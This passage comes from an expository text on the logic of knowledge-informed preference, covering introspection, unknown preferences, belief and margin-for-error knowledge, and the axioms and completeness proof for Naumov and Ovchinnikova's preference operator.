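Several other definitions of preference would also satisfy introspection, such as the every–some rule or the Egli–Milner rule applied inside the cell. Both would make Alex prefer apples to bananas just inside the store, where his apple worlds have ranks 2 and 4 and his banana worlds have ranks 3 and 5. He would know that he has this preference, just as he knows under ▷ that he has none. Even Halldén's comparison, which ignores knowledge, satisfies introspection for two given statements if the ranking is fixed, because the result is the same in every world and the agent cannot be unsure of it.

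This weakens one possible argument for ▷. Naumov and Ovchinnikova want preferences to be the same in all indistinguishable worlds, so they set aside the betterness modality restricted to the cell, which can differ between worlds in the same cell. Introspection is a good reason to reject that modality as an account of known preference, but it is no reason to choose the every–every rule over the every–some rule.

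All of this assumes that the ranking is the same throughout each cell, which some models don't require. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) gives each state its own preference order and defines knowledge in terms of those orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows the order to depend on the world when it states the Egli–Milner rule. If the order can change within a cell, u may rank above u′ under the order in w but not under the one in w′. The last step of the proof then fails, and an agent may have a preference without knowing it.

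### What the definition needs and what it demands

A better argument for ▷ is that it requires little information. Alex only has to rank the worlds in his cell. He doesn't have to estimate how likely bananas are to be on sale, or say how much more he likes one purchase than another.

An agent doesn't need to rank worlds he can tell apart for φ ▷ ψ to be true, because ▷ only compares worlds in the same cell. In a model of voters who are uncertain about one another's preferences, *Strategic Voting and the Logic of Knowledge* (2013) distinguishes global preferences from "local" ones, which keep a ranking only between worlds in the same cell. Switching from global to local rankings never changes whether φ ▷ ψ is true. Happiness, however, requires comparing worlds in different cells. If an agent knows φ, every world where φ is false lies outside the agent's cell, so with a local ranking nobody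 could be happy about anything.

To see what Alex gains by not needing probabilities or strengths of preference, we can add them and check whether the results change. We give each purchase a number that matches his ranking: 5 for apples on sale, 4 for bananas on sale, 3 for apples at the regular price, 2 for bananas at the regular price, and 1 for a cantaloupe at the regular price. The *expected value* of buying a fruit is the average of its numbers, weighted by the probability of each price. Just inside the store, the expected value is between 3 and 5 for apples and 1 for cantaloupes, so apples have the higher expected value whatever the probabilities.

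Whether the agent prefers apples or bananas depends on the probabilities. If apples have a 10% chance of being on sale and bananas a 90% chance, apples are worth 3.2 and bananas 3.8. If we swap the two chances, apples are worth 4.8 and bananas 2.2.

The result can also depend on the spacing of the numbers. Suppose the chance of a sale is 40% for apples and 60% for bananas. With the numbers above, apples win by 3.8 to 3.2. But suppose Alex cares far more about getting a sale price than about which fruit he gets, so that the numbers for apples and bananas are 5 and 4.9 on sale, and 1.1 and 1 at the regular price. Now bananas win by 3.34 to 2.66, although his ranking of apple and banana purchases hasn't changed.

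In a cell with finitely many worlds, if φ ▷ ψ is true, every number in the average for φ is larger than every number in the average for ψ. So φ has the higher expected value for all numbers that respect the ranking and all probabilities that give both statements some chance. If φ ▷ ψ is false, some φ-world is not ranked above some ψ-world. We can then put all the probability on that pair and choose numbers that respect the ranking but do not put φ ahead. So ▷ gives exactly the preferences that hold whatever the probabilities and strengths of preference.

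This robustness requires the agent to have a very orderly ranking. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, apply the same each-against-each comparison to people. They say someone "likes" philosophers if she prefers every philosopher to every non-philosopher. They compare this to "strong belief", where someone finds every possible world in which a statement is true more plausible than every world in which it is false.

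One of the axioms shows how demanding this definition is. If someone likes philosophers and likes musicians, then either all philosophers are musicians or all musicians are philosophers. Otherwise there would be a philosopher who is not a musician and a musician who is not a philosopher, and the person who likes both groups would have to prefer each of these two to the other.

The same argument applies inside an information cell, and it brings back a problem that Doyle and Wellman found in unrestricted comparisons. Suppose a job applicant knows neither the pay nor the hours of the job she will get. If it could be either a well-paid job with long hours or a badly paid one with short hours, she cannot prefer both high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. The first preference would rank the well-paid job above the badly paid one, and the second would rank it below. Von Wright's principle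 allows her both preferences, but ▷ holds the hours fixed only if she knows them. If she learns that the hours are long, she can prefer high pay to low pay, even if she would rather have a badly paid job with short hours than either job with long hours.

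## Preferences an agent has without knowing it

While Alex is outside the store, he has no knowledge-informed preference between any two fruits. But suppose cantaloupes are in fact at the regular price. A friend who has just been inside and knows Alex's tastes might tell him that he would rather have apples than a cantaloupe today. The friend seems to be right, although Alex can't know it yet.

The friend is talking about a *fact-dependent preference*, one that holds or fails depending on facts the agent may not know. Such a preference is an *unknown preference* if it holds in the actual world but fails in some world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A preference can also be unknown because the agent is unsure of its own ranking, but this cannot happen in the fruit shop example, where Alex has the same ranking in every world.

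### Holding the actual prices fixed

We can make the friend's claim precise by comparing only worlds with the actual prices. Alex prefers one fruit to another *at the actual prices* if, among those worlds, he ranks every world where he buys the first above every world where he buys the second. Each of the eight possible combinations of prices then gives a complete order of the three fruits:

| Prices of apples, bananas and cantaloupes | Order, best first |
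|---|---|
| ssr, srr, rrr | Apples, bananas, cantaloupes |
| rsr | Bananas, apples, cantaloupes |
| sss, srs, rrs | Cantaloupes, apples, bananas |
| rss | Cantaloupes, bananas, apples |

Alex prefers apples to cantaloupes in the first two rows, which cover 12 worlds, and cantaloupes to apples in the other 12. Outside the store, he cannot tell any of these worlds apart, so he doesn't know which preference he has. He does know that he has one of the two, and that which one he has depends on the price of cantaloupes.

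When we held prices fixed in an earlier example, the preference had to hold in every group of worlds with the same prices. Whether it does is the same in all 24 worlds, so Alex cannot be ignorant of it. The friend's claim is only about the group that contains the actual world, so whether it is true depends on the facts.

Alex may know that he has a preference at the actual prices and still lack the corresponding knowledge-informed preference. Suppose a sign outside announces that apples and bananas always go on sale together. Then bananas can't be on sale unless apples are too, so Alex knows that he prefers apples to bananas at the actual prices, whatever they are. But he still might buy apples at the regular price, and he ranks regular-price apples below bananas on sale, so "Alex buys apples" ▷ "Alex buys bananas" is false. As long as he hasn't bought anything, if he has a knowledge-informed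 preference between two fruits, he also knows that he has the same preference at the actual prices, because ▷ already compares the worlds with those prices.

### Better worlds in the same cell

The betterness modality restricted to the cell, [≻]'φ, also depends on the facts. It is true in a world w if φ is true in every world that the agent ranks above w and cannot tell apart from w. An agent can be ignorant of it, as in a model that Naumov and Ovchinnikova use to compare what different modalities can express. The model has two worlds, w1 and w2, which the agent cannot tell apart. The agent ranks w2 above w1, and p is false in both.

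Only w2 is better than w1, and p is false in w2, so [≻]'p is false in w1. No world is better than w2, so [≻]'p is vacuously true in w2. If w2 is the actual world, then [≻]'p is true but the agent doesn't know it, because it can't rule out being in w1.

We can see the same thing in the shop. Once Alex knows that apples are on sale and cantaloupes are not, his cell contains six worlds. Let φ be "Alex buys apples":

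| Actual world | Rank | Better worlds in the cell | [≻]'φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssra or srra | 2 | None | True |
| ssrb | 3 | ssra, srra | True |
| srrb | 5 | ssra, srra, ssrb | False |
| ssrc or srrc | 6 | ssra, srra, ssrb, srrb | False |

Alex knows how he ranks these six worlds, but he doesn't know which one he is in. So [≻]' describes where the actual world stands in his ranking more than it describes his tastes, and no formula built from K and ▷ can express where that world stands.

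Let ⊥ be a statement that is false in every world. Then [≻]'⊥ is true exactly when no world in the agent's cell is better than the actual one. The agent can know this only if it ranks no world in its cell above any other. If it ranked one world u in the cell above another world v, then [≻]'⊥ would be false in v, and the agent cannot rule out v. So a person may be in the best situation she considers possible, but she can know it only if nothing she is unsure about matters to her.

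A general law of introspection for betterness would have an equally extreme consequence. Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, considers statements of the form "φ is true in some world at least as good as this one". Agents know all such statements whenever they are true only if the model meets this condition:

If t is at least as good as s, and the agent cannot tell s apart from u, then t is at least as good as u.

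In Liu's models every world is at least as good as itself, so we can let t be s. Then s is at least as good as every world the agent cannot tell apart from it. The same argument works with s and u swapped, so all the worlds in a cell are equally good. Introspection causes no problem for ▷ when the ranking is fixed, but here it would make the agent indifferent to everything it doesn't know.

One of Liu's examples shows that a statement about betterness can be true when the agent seems to have no preference. Someone cannot tell whether she is asleep or awake, and at first she ranks being asleep higher. After someone suggests to her that waking life is not so bad, she ranks neither world above the other. The statement "Some world at least as good as this one is a world where I am asleep" is now true if she is asleep, because her own world counts, and false if she is awake. Liu describes this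 as a preference for being asleep that she has in the asleep world without knowing it. But a person who ranks neither world above the other hardly seems to have a preference. Under ▷, she has no preference and knows that she has none.

### The nearest alternative

Another way to let preference depend on the facts is to pick one world for each option. Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, use a *selection function*, which takes a world w and a statement φ and returns a world where φ is true (a φ-world), intuitively the one most similar to w. They also assign each world a numerical utility. In w, the agent prefers φ to ψ if each statement is true in some world and the selected φ-world has a higher utility than the selected ψ-world. If φ is true in w, the selected φ-world may be w itself.

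In ssrc, the nearest world where Alex buys apples is presumably ssra, which differs only in the purchase. If the numbers follow his ranking, he prefers apples to cantaloupes in ssrc and cantaloupes to apples in sssc. For choices between fruits, then, the nearest-world rule gives the same preferences as holding the actual prices fixed.

But it also lets us compare different prices. In ssrc, Alex prefers cantaloupes to be on sale, because a sale would take him from the bottom of his ranking to the top. In ssra he is indifferent, because he is buying apples anyway. So this preference depends on a purchase he hasn't made yet, and he cannot know whether he has the preference until he makes that purchase.

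All of this depends on which worlds count as near. Osherson and Weinstein propose a strict standard, under which no other φ-world may differ from w in only some of the respects in which the selected world does. This brings back the problem with the grocery receipt. Suppose the language has a variable for the receipt and Alex buys a cantaloupe honestly. Buying apples honestly would change both the purchase and the receipt, while buying them and tricking the register would change only the purchase. The standard therefore selects the world with the trick, and an Alex who hates cheating will seem to prefer cantaloupes for the wrong reason. Their basic system leaves the selection function open, so we could choose the honest world, but then we have to decide which differences matter.

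Because the truth of a preference can vary from world to world, agents can also have preferences about their own preferences. Osherson and Weinstein give the example of a romantic who would rather be lonely than prefer riches to love. We can't express a preference like this with ▷, because an agent's knowledge-informed preferences are the same throughout its cell. So "she prefers riches to love" is true in all the worlds of her cell or in none of them. If it is true in none, any preference for or against it is vacuous. If it is true in all of them, preferring loneliness to it would require a lonely world in the cell to rank above every world in the cell, including itself. This is impossible, so she can have the preference only vacuously, if she knows that she won't be lonely.

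The romantic seems to be imagining a world where she has different tastes. But in Osherson and Weinstein's models the utilities are the same in every world, and only the choice of nearest worlds varies. To represent a person whose tastes might differ from what she thinks they are, we have to let the ranking vary from world to world.

### When an agent does not know its own ranking

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes a mother, Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "Have another" in her head. Katherine has to decide whether to have a second child, but she also wonders whether she wants one, and she doesn't know.

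We can model her with four worlds that she cannot tell apart:

| | She has another child | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Her ranking favours another child | w1 | w2 |
| Her ranking favours having only one | w3 | w4 |

We now replace the single ranking ≻ with a ranking ≻_w for each world w, which is the ranking Katherine has if w is actual. In w1 and w2, she ranks w1 and w3 above w2 and w4, and in w3 and w4 she ranks them the other way round. We evaluate φ ▷ ψ in w as before, but using ≻_w.

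Let φ be "Katherine has another child". Then φ ▷ ¬φ is true in w1 and w2, and ¬φ ▷ φ is true in w3 and w4. Whichever world is actual, she has one of these preferences and doesn't know which. All four worlds are in the same cell, but the ranking changes within it, so introspection fails.

The following condition restores it:

Whenever w ~ w′, the rankings ≻_w and ≻_w′ agree on every pair of worlds in the cell that w and w′ share.

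The earlier proof of introspection then works again, since its last step compares only worlds in the cell. The condition is also necessary for introspection to hold for all statements. If ≻_w ranks some world u in the cell above another, u′, and ≻_w′ does not, we can let p be true only in u and q only in u′. Then p ▷ q is true in w, but the agent does not know it, because it is false in w′. The rankings may differ in any way on worlds outside the cell, or between one cell and another.

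Liu builds a similar condition into a model in which agents rank objects. An agent's ranking can vary from world to world, but it stays the same across worlds that her beliefs do not distinguish. Liu justifies this on the grounds that preference is a state of mind, so a person prefers one thing to another exactly when she believes that she does.

We could also model Katherine with a fixed ranking by treating what she wants as one more fact about the world. Suppose that in every world she ranks w1 and w4, where she gets what she wants, above w2 and w3, where she doesn't. Then neither φ ▷ ¬φ nor ¬φ ▷ φ is true, so she has no preference between having another child and not having one, and she knows that she has none.

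In both models, Katherine can tell the same worlds apart. The models differ on whether she already has a preference that she hasn't found yet, or has no preference until she finds out more about herself. The logic allows both models. Which one is right depends on what desires are, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Do people know what they want?

*Self-intimation*, the view that anyone in a certain state of mind thereby knows it, would justify the condition on rankings. Some philosophers call this view "transparency", but *Introspection, transparency, and desire* separates it from another view with the same name. On that second view, we find out about our own attitudes by attending to the world. For example, a person answers the question "Do I believe it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining. The second view is about how people acquire self-knowledge, and it doesn't imply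 that they always have it.

Lawlor finds self-intimation in the work of Sydney Shoemaker, who holds that desires are self-intimating for anyone who is rational and has the concept of desire. A rational person who wants a drink will say yes to "Shall I give you a drink?" If she understands what wanting is, she will also say yes to "Do you want a drink?"

This is convincing for a thirsty person, but less so for someone who wonders whether she wants to change careers or even, in one of Lawlor's examples, go for a run. Katherine would hesitate over both of Shoemaker's questions. Shoemaker could reply that Katherine doesn't have the desire yet, which is how the model with the fixed ranking describes her.

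Alex Byrne, another philosopher of self-knowledge, calls self-intimation "extremely implausible" in *Knowing What I Want* and offers a belief as a counterexample. Pam has her new officemate's name on the tip of her tongue but cannot retrieve it. She must still believe that his name is Andy, or we could not explain why the name comes back to her on the train home. But while she is searching for it, she is not in a position to know that she believes this.

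Byrne thinks that people have *privileged access* to their minds, meaning that their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. If Jim says he wants tea, we believe him, and he then drinks it with evident satisfaction, which supports what he said. Byrne allows that self-knowledge may be less secure for larger ambitions, such as wanting to run the company or to stay single forever.

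However, privileged access does not support introspection of preference, the principle that an agent who wants something knows that he wants it. If Jim is reliable about his own desires, then when he believes he wants something, he usually does. But he could be right every time he reports a desire and still have many desires he never notices.

Byrne's account of how we know our own minds shows why our desires are harder to know than our beliefs. For belief he proposes the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p". Anyone who follows this rule forms a true belief about herself, because she must already believe p to apply it. A review of Byrne's *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the corresponding rule for desire as "If Ф-ing is a desirable option, believe that you want to Ф". Following this rule can produce a false belief, since a person can judge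 that a run would be desirable and not want to go.

Lawlor also discusses Richard Moran's different view, that a rational person who asks herself whether she wants something normally answers by considering whether it is worth wanting. In deciding that it is, she forms the desire and knows it at the same time. Moran accepts that she can learn of a desire in other ways, such as from a therapist who tells her she wants revenge, but he doesn't regard this as ordinary self-knowledge. Webber (2016) objects that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire.

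On Lawlor's view, Katherine has to use evidence to work out what she wants. As she puts away her son's old clothes, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself "I want another child" to see whether it feels true, and it may not. Lawlor argues that Katherine is inferring the causes of these thoughts and feelings, and that this is a normal way to learn about one's conscious desires.

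Lawlor's evidence is how the search feels to Katherine, who senses that there is a fact about what she wants and that she would be better off knowing it. This is weak evidence on its own, because a person could have that feeling when there is no such fact. Stronger evidence is that she can try out an answer and find herself resisting it. If deciding that she wants a child were enough to make her want one, it would be hard to explain why that answer sometimes doesn't settle the question for her.

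The two accounts are modeled differently. If Katherine discovers a desire, she removes from her cell the worlds where she has the other ranking, just as Alex removes worlds when he reads a price. If she forms a desire by making up her mind, she doesn't need to remove any worlds, but her ranking of them changes. People probably do both, and someone looking back on a particular case may not be able to tell which happened.

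Naumov and Ovchinnikova say that introspection, the principle that people always know their preferences, is false of preferences in general. They adopt it as a law only for the kind of preference that ▷ describes.

### Knowledge with a margin for error

Even with a fixed ranking, introspection depends on ~ being an equivalence relation. This assumption is doubtful when an agent has to judge small differences. A gardener who judges the temperature of her greenhouse by feel may notice a difference of two degrees but not one. She cannot tell 19 degrees from 20, or 20 from 21, but she can tell 19 from 21. So ~ is not transitive, and the worlds no longer divide into separate cells. For each world, we can still collect the worlds she cannot tell apart from it, but these collections can now overlap without being identical.

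Suppose that her plants do best at 20 degrees, less well at 19 and worst at 21, and that she ranks the three worlds accordingly. Does she prefer a temperature of at least 20 to one below 20?

| Actual temperature | Temperatures she cannot rule out | "At least 20" ▷ "below 20" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19, 20 | True, because 20 ranks above 19 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | False, because 21 ranks below 19 |
| 21 | 20, 21 | True, but only vacuously |

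If it is 19 degrees, she has this preference. But she cannot rule out that it is 20 degrees, in which case she wouldn't have it, so she doesn't know that she has it. She knows her ranking and the definition of ▷ as well as Alex does, but she doesn't know exactly which worlds she can rule out.

An imprecise instrument alone does not have this effect. Suppose the agent reads a thermometer that may be off by a degree, and she knows exactly what it shows. If each world's description includes the reading, the worlds she cannot tell apart are those with the same reading, so indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. Introspection fails only if she is also unsure about her own evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that such uncertainty is common, because a person knows something only if it would still be true in cases slightly different from her own. On this view, even knowledge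 of how warm the air feels has a *margin for error*.

In *Logic of confidence*, Naumov and Tao (2015) develop a logic for agents whose data may contain small errors. They replace the relation ~ with a *metric*, which gives the distance between any two worlds from the agent's point of view. A metric satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from w to u is at most the distance from w to v plus the distance from v to u.

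With distances between worlds, we can recover a weaker form of introspection for ▷. Suppose that in any world, the worlds an agent cannot rule out are exactly those within distance 1. Suppose also that every φ-world within distance 2 of the actual world w ranks above every ψ-world within distance 2 of w. Let w′ be any world within distance 1 of w. By the triangle inequality, every world within distance 1 of w′ is within distance 2 of w, so φ ▷ ψ is true in w′. Since this holds for every world the agent cannot rule out in w, the agent knows in w that it prefers φ to ψ.

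Having a preference therefore requires a margin of 1, and a margin of 2 is enough for the agent to know that it has the preference. By the same argument, a margin of 3 is enough for the agent to know that it knows. In the greenhouse at 19 degrees, a margin of 2 includes the world at 21 degrees, where the gardener's preference no longer holds.

### Acting on a false belief

Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he prefer mixing the stuff with tonic and drinking it to leaving it alone?

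Let the bottle contain gin or petrol, and let him drink or not drink, which gives four worlds. He ranks drinking gin highest and drinking petrol lowest. The two worlds where he doesn't drink lie in between and are tied. Suppose also that the bottle looks the same whatever is in it, so that his information doesn't settle the matter. The answer then depends on which worlds we compare:

| Worlds compared | Possible contents | His preference |
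|---|---|---|
| Those with the actual contents | Petrol | Not drinking |
| Those his information leaves open | Gin or petrol | None |
| Those he believes possible | Gin | Drinking |

The second row, knowledge-informed preference, would give the same result even if the bottle did contain gin, because he still could not rule out petrol. That may seem too cautious, since hardly anyone who pours a drink has ruled out petrol. We could reply that a man in an ordinary bar does know what he is drinking, but then the set of worlds he cannot tell apart must depend on more than how the bottle looks.

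To get the third row, we replace ~ with a relation that leads from each world to the worlds the agent believes possible. The actual world need not be one of them. We assume that his beliefs are consistent and that he is never wrong about what he believes, so that all the worlds he believes possible agree on which worlds those are. Preference then works differently in several ways:

- Introspection survives as a law about belief. If he has a belief-based preference, he believes that he has it, and if he believes that he has it, he does. He is wrong about the bottle but not about what he prefers in this sense, which is the connection between preference and belief that Liu adopts.
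- The two alternatives may both come true. Let φ be "he drinks from the bottle" and ψ "he leaves the bottle alone or drinks petrol". He prefers φ to ψ, because in the worlds he believes possible ψ just means leaving the bottle alone. If he drinks, both are true. With knowledge this cannot happen, since the actual world is always in the cell.
- Chains of preferences need more care. If he prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ, then he prefers φ to χ, provided that ψ is true in at least one of the worlds we compare. When we use knowledge, it is enough that ψ is actually true. When we use belief, it isn't, because he may wrongly believe that ψ is false. "He drinks petrol" may be true, but he vacuously prefers everything to it and prefers it to everything.

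This simple version of belief cannot represent how he would respond to the truth. If he learned that the bottle contained petrol, he would have to discard every world he believed possible, leaving none to compare. Liu avoids this by ordering worlds by plausibility and counting a statement as believed if it is true in the most plausible ones. Petrol worlds are then implausible but not excluded. Once the man smells petrol, the most plausible remaining worlds are petrol worlds, and in those he would rather not drink.

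All three comparisons correspond to things people say about one another. A bystander who shouts "You don't want to drink that!" is talking about what is actually in the bottle, and shouts because the man doesn't know what it is. We need his beliefs to explain why he reached for the tonic. Knowledge-informed preference concerns only whether his information is enough to rank one option above the other, and for this man it isn't.

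## The laws of known preference and why they are complete

A law of knowledge-informed preference is a statement that is true in every world of every model, whatever the agent knows and however it ranks the worlds. Introspection of preference is one such law. Naumov and Ovchinnikova give twelve axioms for K and ▷ and prove that every other law follows from them.

### The axioms

Three of the axioms concern knowledge alone. Logicians call the system they form S5:

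- *Truth*, Kφ → φ: whatever the agent knows is true.
- *Negative introspection*, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ: if the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.
- *Distributivity*, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ): if the agent knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, it knows ψ.

The other nine concern preference. As before, ⊥ is a statement that is false in every world.

| Law | In symbols | In words | Why it holds |
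|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection of preference | φ ▷ ψ → K(φ ▷ ψ) | An agent that has a preference knows that it has it | All worlds in a cell share that cell |
| Monotonicity (left) | K(φ → ψ) → (ψ ▷ χ → φ ▷ χ) | An agent that prefers ψ to χ also prefers to χ anything it knows to imply ψ | The φ-worlds in the cell are all ψ-worlds |
| Monotonicity (right) | K(φ → ψ) → (χ ▷ ψ → χ ▷ φ) | An agent that prefers χ to ψ also prefers χ to anything it knows to imply ψ | The φ-worlds in the cell are all ψ-worlds |
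| Strictness | φ ▷ ψ → ¬(φ ∧ ψ) | If the agent prefers φ to ψ, they are not both true | The actual world would have to rank above itself |
| Superiority of falsehood | ⊥ ▷ φ | The agent prefers a contradiction to anything | There are no pairs to check |
| Inferiority of falsehood | φ ▷ ⊥ | The agent prefers anything to a contradiction | There are no pairs to check |
| Transitivity | φ ▷ ψ → (ψ → (ψ ▷ χ → φ ▷ χ)) | If the agent prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ, and ψ is true, it prefers φ to χ | The actual world ranks below every φ-world and above every χ-world |
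| Disjunction (left) | φ ▷ χ → (ψ ▷ χ → (φ ∨ ψ) ▷ χ) | An agent that prefers φ to χ and ψ to χ prefers "φ or ψ" to χ | Every world where "φ or ψ" is true is a φ-world or a ψ-world |
| Disjunction (right) | φ ▷ ψ → (φ ▷ χ → φ ▷ (ψ ∨ χ)) | An agent that prefers φ to ψ and φ to χ prefers φ to "ψ or χ" | Every world where "ψ or χ" is true is a ψ-world or a χ-world |

We derive further laws with two rules. *Modus ponens* takes us from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. *Necessitation* takes us from φ to Kφ, but only if we have proved φ from the axioms alone. If we merely assume that apples are on sale, we can't conclude that Alex knows it.

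For example, when an agent prefers φ to ψ, strictness only rules out that φ and ψ are both true in the actual world. By introspection, the agent knows that it has this preference. By necessitation and distributivity, it therefore knows that φ and ψ are not both true. So φ ▷ ψ → K¬(φ ∧ ψ) is also a law.

Monotonicity has a consequence that can look absurd. If Alex prefers buying apples to buying a cantaloupe, he must also prefer buying apples and having cancer to buying a cantaloupe, because buying apples and having cancer implies buying apples. But this second preference is vacuous, because Alex can prefer apples only if he knows he is healthy. As we saw earlier, if he can't rule out having cancer, he has no preference between the fruits.

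The agent also has to know the implication. In ssra, where Alex buys apples, the statement "if Alex buys a cantaloupe, he buys apples" is true because he doesn't buy a cantaloupe. Once he knows that apples are on sale and cantaloupes are not, he prefers apples to bananas, but he doesn't prefer a cantaloupe to bananas. Monotonicity doesn't apply, because the implication is false in ssrc, which he can't rule out.

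The disjunction laws let a shopper combine preferences. Just inside the store, he prefers apples to a cantaloupe and bananas to a cantaloupe, so he prefers "apples or bananas" to a cantaloupe. Further into the store, he prefers apples to bananas and apples to a cantaloupe, so he prefers apples to "bananas or a cantaloupe". Since he knows that he will buy exactly one of the three fruits, he also prefers buying apples to not buying them.

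With monotonicity, we can split such preferences up again, so an agent prefers "φ or ψ" to "σ or τ" exactly when it prefers each of φ and ψ to each of σ and τ. Von Wright had a similar principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls disjunctive distribution. His version adds negations to each comparison to exclude worlds where both sides are true. We don't need the negations here, because an agent cannot have the preference if its cell contains such a world.

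Some laws of older systems fail for ▷. In Halldén's system, if p is better than q, then "not q" is better than "not p". But when Alex prefers buying apples to buying bananas, he cannot prefer not buying bananas to not buying apples, because he might buy a cantaloupe, and then "not buying bananas" and "not buying apples" would both be true.

### Why transitivity has a condition

Halldén and von Wright also stated transitivity without any condition on the middle statement. We need one for ▷ because some preferences are vacuous. Alex knows that he won't buy pears, so outside the store he vacuously prefers bananas to pears and pears to apples. Unconditional transitivity would make him prefer bananas to apples and, by the same reasoning, apples to bananas, although he has neither preference.

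Unconditional transitivity would make the system inconsistent. For any φ and χ, both φ ▷ ⊥ and ⊥ ▷ χ are axioms, so transitivity would give φ ▷ χ. Every agent would then prefer any statement to any other, and even to itself. In particular, we could prove ⊤ ▷ ⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is true in every world. Strictness would then give ¬(⊤ ∧ ⊤), which is a contradiction.

Halpern's rule avoids this problem by requiring the preferred statement to be true in some world. If the agent prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ, the second preference requires ψ to be true in some world, so ψ cannot be a contradiction.

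The axiom requires ψ to be true in the actual world, but this is more than we need. Suppose that ssrc is actual and that Alex knows the prices of apples and cantaloupes. He prefers apples to bananas and bananas to a cantaloupe, and we want to conclude that he prefers apples to a cantaloupe. The axiom doesn't let us, because he doesn't buy bananas in ssrc. But ssrb is also in his cell, and it ranks below every apple world there and above every cantaloupe world. One such world is enough, so the following stronger law holds:

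φ ▷ ψ → (¬K¬ψ → (ψ ▷ χ → φ ▷ χ)).

Here ¬K¬ψ means that the agent does not know ψ to be false. Naumov and Ovchinnikova note that their axioms imply this law. We can derive it as follows:

1. By the transitivity axiom, if an agent prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ but does not prefer φ to χ, then ψ is false.
2. By necessitation and distributivity, if the agent *knows* that it has these two preferences and lacks the preference for φ over χ, it knows that ψ is false.
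3. An agent always knows which preferences it has and which it lacks. So if it prefers φ to ψ and ψ to χ but not φ to χ, it knows that ψ is false.
4. Therefore, if it has the two preferences and does not know that ψ is false, it prefers φ to χ.

An agent can prefer each of two statements to the other only if it knows that at least one of them is false. Suppose it prefers φ to ψ and ψ to φ, and does not know that ψ is false. By the stronger law, it prefers φ to φ. Any φ-world in its cell would then have to rank above itself, which is impossible, so the cell contains no φ-worlds and the agent knows that φ is false.

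### Defining knowledge from preference

Since an agent prefers a statement to itself exactly when it knows the statement to be false, we can define knowledge in terms of preference:

Kφ ↔ (¬φ) ▷ (¬φ).

The preference for ¬φ over ¬φ holds vacuously if φ is true throughout the cell, because there are no ¬φ-worlds to compare. If φ is false in some world of the cell, the preference fails, because that world would have to rank above itself. Just inside the store, Alex knows that cantaloupes are not on sale, so he "prefers" their being on sale to their being on sale.

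Naumov and Ovchinnikova also derive the equivalence from the axioms. If the agent knows φ, it knows that ¬φ implies ⊥. Since ⊥ ▷ ¬φ is an axiom, left monotonicity gives (¬φ) ▷ (¬φ). Conversely, if the agent has this preference, strictness implies that φ is true. By introspection, the agent knows that it has the preference, so it also knows φ.

We could therefore remove K from the language without reducing what it can express. Naumov and Ovchinnikova keep K because it makes the axioms easier to read. We could not remove ▷, because two shoppers with the same information but different tastes agree on every statement that uses K but not ▷, yet they may prefer different fruits.

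The preferences in this equivalence are all vacuous, so they don't depend on the agent's tastes, and the equivalence doesn't show that knowing is a kind of preferring. An agent that leaves all worlds unranked still knows things, and the equivalence still holds for it. We also couldn't use the equivalence to find out what Alex knows by watching him choose, because nobody can offer him a choice between ¬φ and ¬φ. The equivalence requires two conventions, that vacuous preferences count and that no world ranks above itself.

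Jiang and Naumov use the same idea in their logic of liking kinds of people. They define "everyone is a philosopher" as "I am a philosopher, I like philosophers, and I like non-philosophers". If there were a non-philosopher, the speaker would have to rank herself both above and below that person.

### What completeness means

We have established laws in two ways, by showing that they are true in every model and by proving them from the axioms. The textbook *Logic 2* calls a statement valid, relative to a kind of model, if it is true at all worlds in all models of that kind. An axiom system is *sound* if every statement we can prove is valid, and *complete* if we can prove every valid statement.

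To prove soundness, we check that each axiom is valid, for the reasons in the table, and that the two rules never lead from valid statements to an invalid one. Completeness is harder to prove because it also covers laws that nobody has thought of. If we had forgotten an axiom, all our proofs would still be correct, but some laws might have no proof.

Naumov and Ovchinnikova prove strong completeness. If a statement cannot be proved from a set of premises, even an infinite one, then all the premises are true and the statement is false in some world of some model. This rules out the problem Seligman and Girard found with infinite lists of claims in strict ceteris paribus logic. Here, if the claims in every finite selection from a list can be true together, no contradiction can be proved from the list, so by strong completeness the whole list is true in some world.

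Completeness guarantees that no law of ▷, as defined here, is missing, but it is not evidence that people's preferences obey these laws.

The axioms are also complete for the models in which the ranking can vary between cells but not within them. All twelve remain valid there, and any statement we can't prove from them fails in some model with a fixed ranking, which is a special case of these models. So the same laws hold for people whose tastes are fixed and for people whose tastes might have been different but who always know what they are.

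### Building worlds out of statements

To prove completeness, we have to show that every statement without a proof is false in some world. We start with only the statements, so we build the worlds from them.

A set of statements is *consistent* if we cannot derive a contradiction from it. It is *maximal consistent* if it is consistent and adding any other statement would make it inconsistent. Such a set contains either φ or ¬φ for every statement φ, so it is a complete description of a world. We can extend any consistent set to a maximal consistent one (Lindenbaum's lemma). When we can list all the statements, we do this by going through the list and adding each one that keeps the set consistent.

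The *canonical model* has all the maximal consistent sets as its worlds. We want a statement to be true in exactly those worlds that contain it, so we read ~ and ≻ off from the statements:

- w ~ u if u contains φ whenever w contains Kφ.
- w ≻ u if w ~ u and w contains some preference φ ▷ ψ such that φ is in w and ψ is in u.

We therefore rank one world above another only when some preference requires it, and we never rank worlds in different cells.

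We still have to check that this is a model of the right kind. The S5 laws make ~ an equivalence relation. Strictness ensures that no world ranks above itself, because w ≻ w would require w to contain φ ▷ ψ, φ and ψ.

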